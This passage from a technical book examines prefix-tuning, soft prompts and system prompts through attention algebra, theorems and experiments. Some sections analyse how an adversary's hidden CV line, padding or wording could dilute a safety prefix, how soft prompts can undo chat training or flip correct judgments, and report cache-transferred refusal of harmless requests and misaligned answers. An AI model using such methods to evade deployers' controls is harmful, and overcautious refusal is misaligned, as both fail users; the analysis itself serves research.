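Terms without $o_j$ are the same for every token, so they cancel in the softmax. The term $\mu^\top H o_j$ remains, and it raises the scores of tokens whose vectors match $\mu$ under $H$ and lowers the scores of others, which the prefix could not do in the first layer. For the recruiter's model, training might produce a $\mu$ that lowers the score of anything resembling an instruction. But the adjustment would be the same at every position that attends to the hidden line. Only $o_i^\top H o_j$ involves both the token attending and the token attended to, and the prefix only scales that term down, while fine-tuning can alter $H$ itself.

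Real models also have feedforward networks and dozens more layers, which complicate the indirect effect. Petrov and colleagues acknowledged that they experimented mostly on toy problems and left open how far the limits apply to large models. The first version of their paper claimed that prefix-tuning is "strictly less expressive" than fine-tuning, but they changed this to "potentially less expressive" in the version published in 2024. The next chapter covers their theorems about capacity and the tasks on which they tested them.

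Wang and colleagues argued that the fixed ratio isn't what limits prefix-tuning in large models. They plotted final-layer attention in LLaMA2-7B-Chat before and after prefix-tuning, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest, and found that the pattern changed a lot. They also compared internal vectors at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of vectors differ only by rotation and scale. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 vectors lowered it to 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796.

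The similarity scores can't show whether a prefix changes the relative weights of content tokens, since it would shift a layer's output even if those weights stayed the same. The attention plots are more relevant evidence, though they cover only one example from each of two datasets. The two-layer algebra shows that the relative weights can change after the first layer, and the plots suggest that they change a lot in practice. Neither the algebra nor the plots show whether training can control this change precisely enough to make a model ignore one sentence and read the next.

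### How the share falls with length

The total $C_i$ grows with every token of content, while $S_i$ has a fixed number of terms. To see how fast the share falls, take a head in which each of ten prefix vectors has a score of 2 and each content token has a score of 0. The raw weights are 7.4 and 1, so with $n$ content tokens

$$\alpha = \frac{10 \times 7.4}{10 \times 7.4 + n}$$

The prefix gets 42% of the attention when the input is 100 tokens, the length of a short message. Its share falls to 7% at 1,000 tokens and 0.7% at 10,000 tokens, the length of a long report.

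A higher score would let the prefix keep more of the attention on long input. For the prefix to have half the attention at 10,000 tokens, each of its ten vectors needs a raw weight of 1,000. The raw weight is the exponential of the score, so a score of about 6.9 is enough. Training can reach such a score because the keys in prefix-tuning are free parameters and can grow larger. At 100 tokens, however, the same prefix takes 99% of the attention, and that head passes on almost nothing from the user's message.

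| Content tokens | Prefix share, score 2 | Prefix share, score 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 | 0.09 |

The general rule is easier to see in terms of the odds. If every prefix vector scores $s$ points above every content token, then

$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = s + \ln p - \ln n$$

Ten times as much content lowers the right-hand side by 2.3. A developer can make up for this by raising $s$ by 2.3 or by using ten times as many vectors. Adding vectors soon becomes impractical, because keeping the share at 0.42 for 10,000 tokens would take 1,000 of them, and Li and Liang found no further benefit beyond about 200 even for summarising news articles. Raising the scores is more practical. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the weight on any one token falls as $1/n$ under softmax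 when scores stay within fixed limits, while the gap in scores needed to prevent this grows only as $\log n$. The gap that suits one length is still wrong for another, and training only on short messages does not push the scores toward the larger gap that long ones need.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this kind of dilution in a small Qwen model they trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. On one set of web queries, the model was right 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). In layer 19 of 28, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the size of the output barely changed. Some individual attention heads still picked out the correct document more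 often than the model named it.

The exact figures don't carry over to prefixes, because a document in the middle of a collection isn't a learned prefix, and the full collection included, for each question, 24 documents chosen because they resembled a right answer. The fixes that Gollapudi and colleagues tried are still informative. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents helped, because it widens the gaps between scores. Adding a term to the softmax's denominator that grows with length barely helped. Such a term reduces every document's weight by the same proportion, as a prefix does, so within a layer the correct document gains nothing relative to the others. Combining the logarithmic scaling with a method that made some layers attend to fewer documents raised accuracy at a million tokens from 0.2% to 20.0%.

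### What an adversary gains from length and wording

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, a head's output approaches $o_i$, its output without the prefix. If this happened in every head at every position, the model would behave as if it had no prefix. Padding the input is therefore a threat mainly when the frozen model would do what the adversary wants on its own. This applies to a prefix that makes an otherwise compliant model refuse certain requests, or one that stops a model from following instructions in documents.

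Padding takes attention from the adversary's hidden line in the CV as well as from the prefix, and for a given query the ratio between the two stays the same. An adversary who wants the model to follow an order it wouldn't follow by default therefore gains less from padding than the prefix's falling share of attention suggests.

Wording can matter much more than length. If an adversary adds 20 tokens with a score of 5 to the 100 ordinary tokens of the earlier example, each has a raw weight of 148. Together they take as much attention as almost 3,000 ordinary tokens, and the prefix share drops from 0.42 to 0.02. Adding 9,900 tokens that the head finds irrelevant, with raw weights of 0.01, only lowers the share to 0.27. Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove a general version of this in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*. How sharply scores must separate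 tokens at a given length $n$ depends on how many competitors score close to the maximum. Earlier analyses reached different answers, from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$, because they made different assumptions about those competitors.

The adversary's text can also reduce $S_i$ without adding tokens. The prefix's keys are fixed, but the query at the position where the model generates its answer comes from a vector that earlier layers have computed partly from the adversary's text. Different text can therefore produce a query that matches the prefix's keys less well. The worked example leaves this effect out because it holds $S_i$ constant.

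The prefix's share of attention is a poor predictor of behaviour for several other reasons. The share varies between heads, and training can produce a prefix that gets most of the attention in some heads and very little in others. A value vector with a large norm can have an effect even when its share is small, although one large enough to matter at 0.7% will dominate the head's output at 42%. The causal mask also preserves part of the prefix's influence. The token at position 100 attends to the prefix and at most 100 content tokens, so in the example the prefix's share stays at 42% for that token however much text follows. Higher layers store keys and values that carry this influence, and tokens at position 10,000 can attend to them. Dilution is greatest for the last tokens, which are normally the model's answer.

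The same arithmetic applies to a system prompt. It usually has more tokens than a soft prompt, so it may start with a larger share of attention, but ten times as much content still lowers the log-odds of that share by 2.3 if the scores stay the same. A later chapter gives measurements of how system prompts lose influence in long conversations.

### Moving the prefix out of the softmax

Wang and colleagues blame the weak performance of prefix-tuning in large models on this trade-off. A prefix that is long compared with the input drowns out the input, and one that is short compared with the input has little effect, which they consider a growing problem now that models write long chains of reasoning before answering. Their method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, removes the shared denominator in four steps:

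1. Compute attention over the content and attention over the prefix separately, and mix the results with a constant in place of $\alpha$.
2. Approximate the prefix's part with a function $\phi$ that acts on the query alone, so that the sum over prefix vectors becomes a fixed matrix.
3. Replace that matrix with a trainable one, $M$, which no longer has to correspond to any set of prefix vectors.
4. Drop the remaining denominator and let $M$ absorb the mixing constant.

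This leaves

$$o_i^{\text{PMT}} = o_i + \phi(q_i)^\top M$$

The content now keeps its full weight, and the added term has no denominator that grows with $n$. The term still depends on the query, so an adversary who can influence the query can also influence the term.

The result is more like an adapter, a small trained network inside the model, than a prefix. It fits the form that He and colleagues give for adapters, in which the change is added. A developer has to change the attention code, because $M$ can't go in the KV cache of an unmodified model. For LLaMA2-7B, the method trains 16.9 million parameters, about as many as a LoRA of rank 32.

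Wang and colleagues first compared the methods on three classification tasks with one training example per class, which meant 28 examples for emotions in Reddit comments, 14 for the topics of Wikipedia abstracts and 6 for questions about dates. They averaged the accuracy over five runs:

| Task | Model | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 5.6% | 36.2% | 32.7% | 45.2% |
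| Emotions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Topics | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Topics | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 82.0% | 89.5% | 94.4% | 96.9% |
| Dates | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 21.3% | 67.4% | 38.8% | 71.2% |
| Dates | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% |

On average, PrefixMemory-Tuning scored 8.1 points higher than LoRA and 29.4 points higher than ordinary prefix-tuning. The lead over prefix-tuning is hard to interpret because prefix-tuning on LLaMA2 had learned almost nothing on two of the three tasks, where random guessing would score 3.6% (28 emotions) and 16.7% (six dates). The paper gives a single constant learning rate, and Li and Liang had found prefix-tuning very sensitive to that setting. Prefix-tuning doesn't always fail on newer models, since it beat a LoRA of similar size on Llama 3.1 8B in the previous chapter's cross-lingual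 comparison.

These tasks also don't test dilution. Their inputs are short and the prefix had 32 vectors, so if the trade-off was responsible, the prefix probably took too much attention away from the input. No experiment lengthened the content while holding everything else constant.

The larger tests compared PrefixMemory-Tuning only with LoRA. After direct preference optimisation on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, PrefixMemory-Tuning raised a Qwen model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of following instructions, by 4.66 points, compared with 3.52 for LoRA. With 50,000 training examples in mathematics, it scored 60.0% to LoRA's 47.5% on one set of competition problems, 23.3% to 16.7% on another, and 62.5% to 23.9% on a third test.

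These results make PrefixMemory-Tuning a credible rival to LoRA, but they don't show that moving the prefix out of the softmax explains its performance. The method also replaces a few prefix vectors with a full trainable matrix, which can shift a head's output in many more directions, and the experiments don't separate the effects of the two changes. Wang and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say its design still needs thorough ablation, meaning tests that remove one part at a time. They also did not test it on content written to oppose the trained behaviour.

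## What a prefix can and cannot make a frozen model do

In each attention head, a learned prefix can only replace part of the output with a mixture of the prefix's own value vectors. Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prefix can bring out and combine skills a frozen model already has, but can't teach it a skill that needs new attention patterns. Most experiments since then fit this claim, but it is hard to test on large models because nobody has a list of their skills.

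### How many outputs one vector can select

Prefixes can express more than soft prompts of the same length, as explained in an earlier chapter. Soft prompts can in turn express more than written prompts. Copying a written prompt's embeddings gives a soft prompt with the same effect, but most soft prompts don't match any text.

A single soft-prompt vector can elicit more distinct completions than a single text token. If a model always picks the most probable next token, a one-token prompt fully determines the output, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows at most $V$ completions. Petrov and colleagues tried all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 distinct completions. When they varied a single soft-prompt vector instead, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences, even without an exhaustive search.

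They also proved that one vector can be enough for any output at all. For any vocabulary size $V$ and length $N$, there is a transformer with one attention layer that generates the tokens numbered $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ when its input starts with the vector

$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V}\right)$$

Each entry of the vector stores one token of the answer. One attention head copies the vector, another finds the current position, and the feedforward layers extract the matching entry and convert it to a token. In a second theorem, the vector stores a one-token reply to every possible one-token input. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign those replies. One vector can specify any of these assignments, while a one-token written prompt can select at most ten of them.

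Petrov and colleagues designed the weights of these transformers by hand to read answers from a table, and they point out that real models don't work like this. The theorems show what the architecture allows, and only the LLaMA count concerns a model trained on text.

Written prompts also have limits. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any written prompt of reasonable length solves a given task is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is a worst-case result about transformers built for the proof, and automated searches still find useful prompts in practice. The paper also proves that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help. Prompts much longer than the task tend to produce the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional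 to the task avoid both problems.

Greater expressive power doesn't guarantee better results. In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), prefix-tuning did worse overall than soft prompts, although it had more parameters.

### Small models with known skills

Petrov and colleagues tested their claim on transformers they had trained from scratch, so they knew which tasks each had learned. They trained the first, which had one layer and one head, to sort ten digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order.

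Petrov and colleagues trained a second model on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A third model, with 40 layers, learned the same four tasks. They then trained prefixes of ten vectors to make it do two tasks it had never seen. One was to sort the digits and add one to each. The other was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2.

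| Skills from training | Target | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after training weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort up | Sort down | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Sort up, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Count occurrences | 1% | Not reported |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Count occurrences | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

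The first model sorts by attending to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this order, but a prefix can't, because it leaves the relative attention weights of the content tokens unchanged. In the second model, different heads had specialised in different tasks. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works on all four tasks at once and that the prefix's contribution determines which result the feedforward layer outputs.

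The last row of the table rules out a shortage of parameters as the explanation. The rank-1 LoRA changed only the feedforward layers and had exactly as many parameters as the 12-vector prefix that scored 0%.

The failure to reverse the sorting order follows from the algebra, since that model has only one layer. The counting result is less certain, because in deeper models a prefix can change attention after the first layer. We know only that training didn't find a prefix that works, and prefix-tuning is sensitive to its settings.

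### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. A model trained on many tasks has to infer the current task from the context. If training goes well, the model approximates Bayesian inference, in which each new token updates the probabilities of the tasks seen in training, so a prompt works as extra evidence about which task is the current one.

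They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best prediction for the next flip is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Genewein and colleagues then looked for prompts that would adapt the network to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. If the prompt is six flips with one head, the formula gives 2/8, or 25%, which is too high. The prediction will also keep shifting with every new flip, although flips of a known coin carry no information about its bias. A long enough sequence with 20% heads would fix both problems. They tried every sequence of six flips, and none made the network predict optimally. A soft prompt of six vectors did, and its effect lasted well beyond the 50 flips used in its training.

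The second target was a mixture, with half the sequences from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that does so 80% of the time. The best predictor would consider only these two coins and quickly identify the right one from the flips. But flips in the prompt can only narrow the network's estimate around a single value. If the prompt contains three heads and three tails, that estimate centers on a fair coin. After one more head, the network should predict heads with a probability of 5/9, or 56%, while the best prediction for the mixture is 68%.

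No prefix method reached the best possible performance on the mixture, even with 25 vectors, although the network had seen coins of both kinds in training. Soft prompts did improve on the unprompted network. On the transformer, LoRA and full fine-tuning both reached the best possible performance. According to the theory, an ideal prompt exists when the target is a single task from training, but may not exist for a mixture of training tasks or a substantially new task.

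The theory strictly covers only prompts made of real tokens, and soft prompts can depart far from it. In another experiment, Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a transformer whose weights were still random. The prompted network came close to the best performance on the two-coin mixture, although it got worse quickly on sequences longer than 50 flips. Since a random network has learned nothing, the soft prompt must have used computations that the architecture happens to provide.

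This makes "existing skills" a looser idea than it first appears. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) says a new task must be "not too different" from those in pretraining, so that the weights already contain the necessary circuits. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large model. Without an independent test of what the model could already do, any success with a prefix could be taken as proof that the model already had the skill.

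### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, construct a transformer that can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function whose output doesn't change too abruptly. They divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite list of possible functions, and the prompt selects which one the transformer computes. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes a later version that needs only one attention head, but notes that this version has no training method or experiments. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) works out how long such prompts must be for a given accuracy.

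These constructions again use weights chosen for the purpose. But for any single transformer layer that meets some mild conditions, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that they can construct two training examples, ending in the same token, such that no prompt of any length makes the layer answer both correctly.

The prompts can also be impractically long. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculate that one published construction needs a prompt of size greater than $10^{10^{640}}$ to store two short input-output pairs. They also prove that, for every transformer, the number of pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length, and that beyond some point a longer prompt stores no more. The proof relies on the vectors having a limited size, which limits how fast the output can change as the prompt changes.

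Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They prove that a one-layer transformer with random weights can, with the right soft prompt, approximate any reasonably smooth function. The soft prompt makes attention imitate an old statistical method, which estimates a function at a point $x$ by averaging known values $y_i$ at points $x_i$ and giving nearby points more weight:

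$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right) y_i}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2\right)}$$

Here $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The formula has the form of a softmax average. Expanding the square gives a dot product of $x$ and $x_i$, a term that depends only on $x_i$, and a term that depends only on $x$ and cancels. Each soft-prompt vector can therefore store one example, with a key that represents $x_i$ and a value that represents $y_i$. Hsu and Lai find the vectors by solving systems of linear equations.

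The input in this proof is a single vector $x$, so the soft prompt doesn't need to change the relative weights of different content tokens. The position of $x$ also attends to itself, which would distort the average, so Hsu and Lai raise the soft prompt's attention scores until it receives nearly all the attention. The input then affects the output only by determining which stored examples get the most weight.

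A table like this needs many entries. If the inputs vary along $D$ independent dimensions, and the function changes at a limited rate, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+D)}$ with $n$ vectors. Halving the bound takes about three times as many vectors when $D$ is 1 and 64 times as many when $D$ is 10, and text varies along far more dimensions. The universality theorems and Petrov's experiments are therefore compatible. A long enough prompt can store answers for a frozen network to look up. But sorting digits or counting repeats requires comparing the input's tokens with one another, and a prefix still depends on the attention patterns in the frozen weights to do that.

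### Reasoning with trained keys and values

Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct challenge from a practical model in *ReasonCACHE*, where they used ordinary prefix-tuning to improve reasoning. They trained a prefix for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning per question, the model scored 41.92%, higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same examples. Its answers were also 34% shorter than those of the fully fine-tuned model.

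On school mathematics, using a Llama 2 model, the prefix needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. In a separate comparison, it needed 46% fewer parameters. On AIME, a mathematics competition with harder problems, the prefix left accuracy unchanged at about 13%, while training the weights lowered it to about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that their training examples were too short to teach the extended reasoning these problems need.

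They explain the gains with a theorem about one attention layer. A head's output is an average of values, so it can't point in a direction that no combination of those values covers. The theorem counts how many new directions each method can add for a given input:

$$D_{\text{LoRA}} = \min(t, r, \nu), \qquad D_{\text{prefix}} = \min(p, \nu)$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the LoRA, $p$ is the number of prefix vectors, $t$ is the number of independent directions among the input vectors, and $\nu$ is the number of directions that the existing values don't cover. If $t$ and $\nu$ are large, a LoRA of rank 16 can add 16 directions and a prefix of 64 vectors can add 64. LoRA changes the values only by acting on the input, so it can add few directions when the input is very uniform, even if its rank is high.

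This is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' findings, because the theorem concerns a different ability. A LoRA that changes only queries and keys scores zero, yet it can rearrange attention over the content, which reversing the sorting order required. Although a prefix can supply more new values, changing the weights can alter how the model selects among the existing ones.

The experimental comparison has a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues applied LoRA only to the key and value matrices, whereas the LoRA that learned to count occurrences changed the feedforward layers. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct could also reason before it had the prefix, and the prefix may have helped it use that ability more effectively. The same explanation could apply to Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts, described in an earlier chapter, which recovered most of the gains from reinforcement learning. Still, the better scores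 on science questions and software bugs are hard to dismiss. If they come from existing skills, a capable model has a great deal for a prefix to bring out.

### Which fine-tuned behaviours travel in the cache

Researchers can also examine the division between prefixes and weights by fine-tuning a model and testing which parts of the change its KV cache carries. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. They then had each original model generate answers from its fine-tuned version's cache, and vice versa.

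| Fine-tuned behaviour | Original model, fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model, original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions: answering in German or in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Dispositions: harmful tendencies learned from bad advice, agreeing with users about geography | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears |
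| Capabilities: extracting records, parsing commands, converting Georgian and Hungarian spelling to sounds | Mostly does not appear | Mostly remains |

After training on bad medical advice, one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but did so 4.8% of the time with the fine-tuned model's cache. Writing in lowercase, however, transferred only about half the time in the same model, and converting spelling to sounds transferred only in part. Two capabilities also declined when Loos and Eberle replaced the cache for the generated answer as well as for the prompt.

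When Loos and Eberle replaced the cache one token at a time, most of the effect came from a few positions whose tokens were the same in every training example, such as the system prompt, the role markers and the last token before the answer. They suggest that LoRA may act like learned steering that the model writes into those positions, which would make it resemble a learned prefix.

The copied cache only partly resembles a learned prefix, because it also covers the user's message and varies with it, while the prefix is fixed. A failed transfer doesn't prove that no prefix could supply a capability, since gradient descent can find keys and values that the fine-tuned model would never compute. Higher learning rates and full fine-tuning made the models less dependent on the cache. But the pattern agrees with Petrov's claim, and it may help to explain *ReasonCACHE*, because step-by-step reasoning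 was among the behaviours that transferred. Refusal transferred too, which suggests that a prefix might make a model more cautious.

### How close a behaviour is to the surface

If a soft prompt mainly brings out what a model can already do, the number of vectors it needs may show how accessible a behaviour is. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, calls this number the conditional distance:

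$$C = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le T\,\}$$

$L(n)$ is the loss with the best soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and $T$ is the loss at which the behaviour counts as present. When no threshold was obvious, Nordby looked for the prompt length at which extra vectors stopped helping.

Small models with 70 to 410 million parameters needed very few soft-prompt vectors to repeat a single token. In the largest, one vector reduced the loss from 19.8 to 0.16, and four reduced it to 0.0003. Predicting chess moves took many more. The 70-million-parameter model kept improving up to about 512 vectors, and even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby takes this as a sign that the models had no real chess skill, only fragments that a long soft prompt could use. The number of vectors is an imperfect measure, since a large number may also mean that training stopped too early, and most of these runs stopped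 before they had converged.

Nordby also tried to undo a model's chat training, using a soft prompt trained only to predict ordinary text. On ordinary web text, TinyLlama's chat version had a loss 0.025 higher than the original model. When both had soft prompts of 64 vectors, the difference fell to 0.009. The chat version still tended to write dialogues, but it became more willing to go along with questionable requests. This is a partial reversal in one model with 1.1 billion parameters.

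*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) used soft prompts to test whether larger models keep their correct answers. The models had 8 to 35 billion parameters and judged whether short logical arguments were valid and whether sets of statements could all be true together. Chen trained soft prompts to turn "valid" into "invalid" and "cannot all be true" into "can all be true". Extra premises can never justify either change, so a model that switched its answer made a mistake.

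With new wordings and rephrased questions, the soft prompts reversed 72% to 90% of the targeted correct answers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 53% to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B. In Gemma's validity test, random vectors of matching size reversed fewer than 1%. The main test set had only six logical forms for each of the two answers Chen tried to change, but the soft prompts also reversed more answers than random vectors when Chen divided the forms in other ways.

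The soft prompts mostly made the models prefer one answer whatever the argument, and didn't teach them a different logic. In the main tests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave that answer at least 96% of the time. A prefix can easily produce such a preference, since adding a fixed vector to the output can be enough. This preference also overrode judgments the models could make correctly.

Gradient descent works the same way whether the target agrees with a model's earlier training or opposes it. A developer can train a prefix that makes refusals more likely, and anyone else with the weights can train one that makes them less likely. Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts can't create new skills, a prompt that elicits harmful behaviour from a safety-trained model shows that the training hid the behaviour without removing it. A deployer benefits if a short soft prompt makes the model more cautious,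 but still doesn't know how many vectors it would take to make it less cautious.

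## Learned prefixes compared with written system prompts

A system prompt and a learned prefix both act on the model through attention to the start of the sequence. A deployer choosing between them needs to know how strongly each changes the model's behaviour, how much it costs to run, whether outsiders can read or extract it, and who can install and revise it.

### A safety patch and a one-line instruction

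Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, propose that a company fix safety problems in a released model by sending customers a soft prompt, as software companies send patches between major versions. The company would train 50 vectors to make the released model imitate a safer version that it has but isn't ready to release, and customers would place the vectors ahead of their input. For Llama 2 7B, the patch contains about 205,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

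Training has two stages. The first uses the likelihood loss on answers written by the safer model, the teacher. The second uses a preference loss on pairs of answers, with the teacher's answer preferred over the unpatched model's. The first stage alone produced fluent text but reduced toxicity only a little, while the second alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

Arif and colleagues compared the patched model with the teacher, the unpatched model, and the unpatched model with a written instruction such as "Generate safe responses." They ran three tests:

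- **Toxicity:** The model continues a passage that tends to provoke toxic text. The score is the share of passages for which at least one of five continuations is toxic.
- **Gender bias:** The score is the share of generated sentences that contain a gendered word such as "he" or "she".
- **Harmful requests:** The score is the ASR on 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection.

| Test | Model | Unpatched | Written instruction | Patch | Teacher |
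|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Toxicity | Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% |
| Toxicity | Aya 23 8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Gender bias | Llama 2 7B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender bias | Vicuna 7B | 44% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender bias | Vicuna 13B | 42% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | Gemma 2 9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
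| Harmful requests | Mistral 7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | Llama 3 8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The patch did about as well as the teacher, and on toxicity it beat the teacher on two of the three models. It also came close to a LoRA with 200 times as many parameters. On Llama 2 7B, the average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.24 with the patch and 0.21 with the LoRA, on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch slowed generation by 2.5% and the LoRA by 24%.

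The written instruction is a weak baseline, however. The toxicity tests used pretrained models without safety training, and a model trained mainly to continue text is unlikely to follow a sentence like "Generate safe responses." In the harmful-request tests, where the models had been tuned to follow instructions, one sentence lowered the ASR by 13 to 40 points. A fairer comparison would have used a longer system prompt with specific rules and examples, as a deployer would normally write. Written instructions also improved the patch itself when used as its starting point. When training on Llama 2 7B started from the embeddings of an instruction, 82% of the toxicity passages produced no toxic continuation, compared with 34% when it started from random vectors.

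The perfect scores on harmful requests are hard to interpret because a patch that made the model refuse everything would also score 0%, and Arif and colleagues report no test of harmless requests. In all three models, the fluency figures for the patched model and the teacher are identical to four decimal places. Two models that word their refusals differently should not match that closely, so the table may contain an error.

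Some of the improvement on the other tests may come from blander writing. In two published samples, one prompt was about a friend who likes grey and the other about a friend who likes collecting, but the patched Vicuna 7B answered both with almost the same description of a sociable friend who enjoys travelling. A stock answer like this contains no gendered words and reads fluently. In another experiment, a patch trained only against gender bias reduced toxicity in Llama 2 7B from 0.78 to 0.05, as much as the patch trained against toxicity did. The results are good evidence that 50 trained vectors can change a model far more than one sentence can, but they don't show how the patch would compare with a carefully written system prompt.

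### Replacing a long document with a prefix

Many system prompts include reference material, such as a product manual or a company's policies, which takes up space in the KV cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained much shorter prefixes, which they call Cartridges, to replace such documents. They train each prefix with the KL loss, using questions and answers that the frozen model writes about each piece of the document.

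In tests on documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the prefixes worked as well as keeping the text in context and used 38.6 times less memory on average. A server handling many users, each with a different document, could generate 26.4 times as much text per second. For Llama 3 8B, a document of 100,000 tokens takes about 13 GB of cache, and at the average ratio the prefix would take 0.34 GB.

A prefix can also cover a document too long for the model to read at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on a 484,000-token grammar of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model limited to 128,000 tokens. With the prefix, the model's translations scored up to 11 points higher than when it read only the beginning of the book.

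Producing a prefix this good for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors, whereas a written document needs only one pass through the model. The training is worthwhile when many questions concern the same document. Replacing an ordinary system prompt of a few hundred tokens with a trained prefix would save little, because the prompt's cache is small and the server can already share it between requests.

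Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored the same documents in LoRAs. At about 0.6 GB, the prefix scored 4.5 points higher than the LoRA on Kalamang translation. The difference was larger on MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to the documents. The model's MMLU score fell from 54.7 to 45.3 as the LoRA grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, but only from 54.7 to 54.3 as the prefix grew from 0.15 to 0.96 GB.

How far a document can shrink depends on its contents. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a separate prefix for each document in several large collections and gave Qwen3-8B the right prefix for each question:

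| Documents | No document | Full text | Prefix, 2× shorter | 20× shorter | 100× shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Company reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |

A learned prefix a hundredth the length of the support notes scored as well as the full text. For company reports, a prefix a twentieth of the length scored about a third lower than the text, because the questions require exact figures from dense tables. Text is therefore still the better choice where exact figures matter.

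Combining prefixes is harder than combining texts. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained prefixes for companies' annual reports and found that the model could answer questions about both companies. Hardalov and colleagues tried the same with 20 patients' records, and accuracy fell from 73.6% with only the right patient's prefix to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was worse than with no records. Eyuboglu and colleagues used only two prefixes at a time and measured the probability of reference answers, which may be why they missed the problem.

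Hardalov and colleagues trained each prefix to work alongside others by including other patients' prefixes in a quarter of the training examples. Accuracy with all 20 prefixes loaded then rose to 77.8%, compared with 65.5% when the model was given ten patients' records at a time as text. A single prefix trained on the whole collection worked much less well. On the company reports, it never scored above 14.1, while separate prefixes a twentieth the length of the documents scored 45.0.

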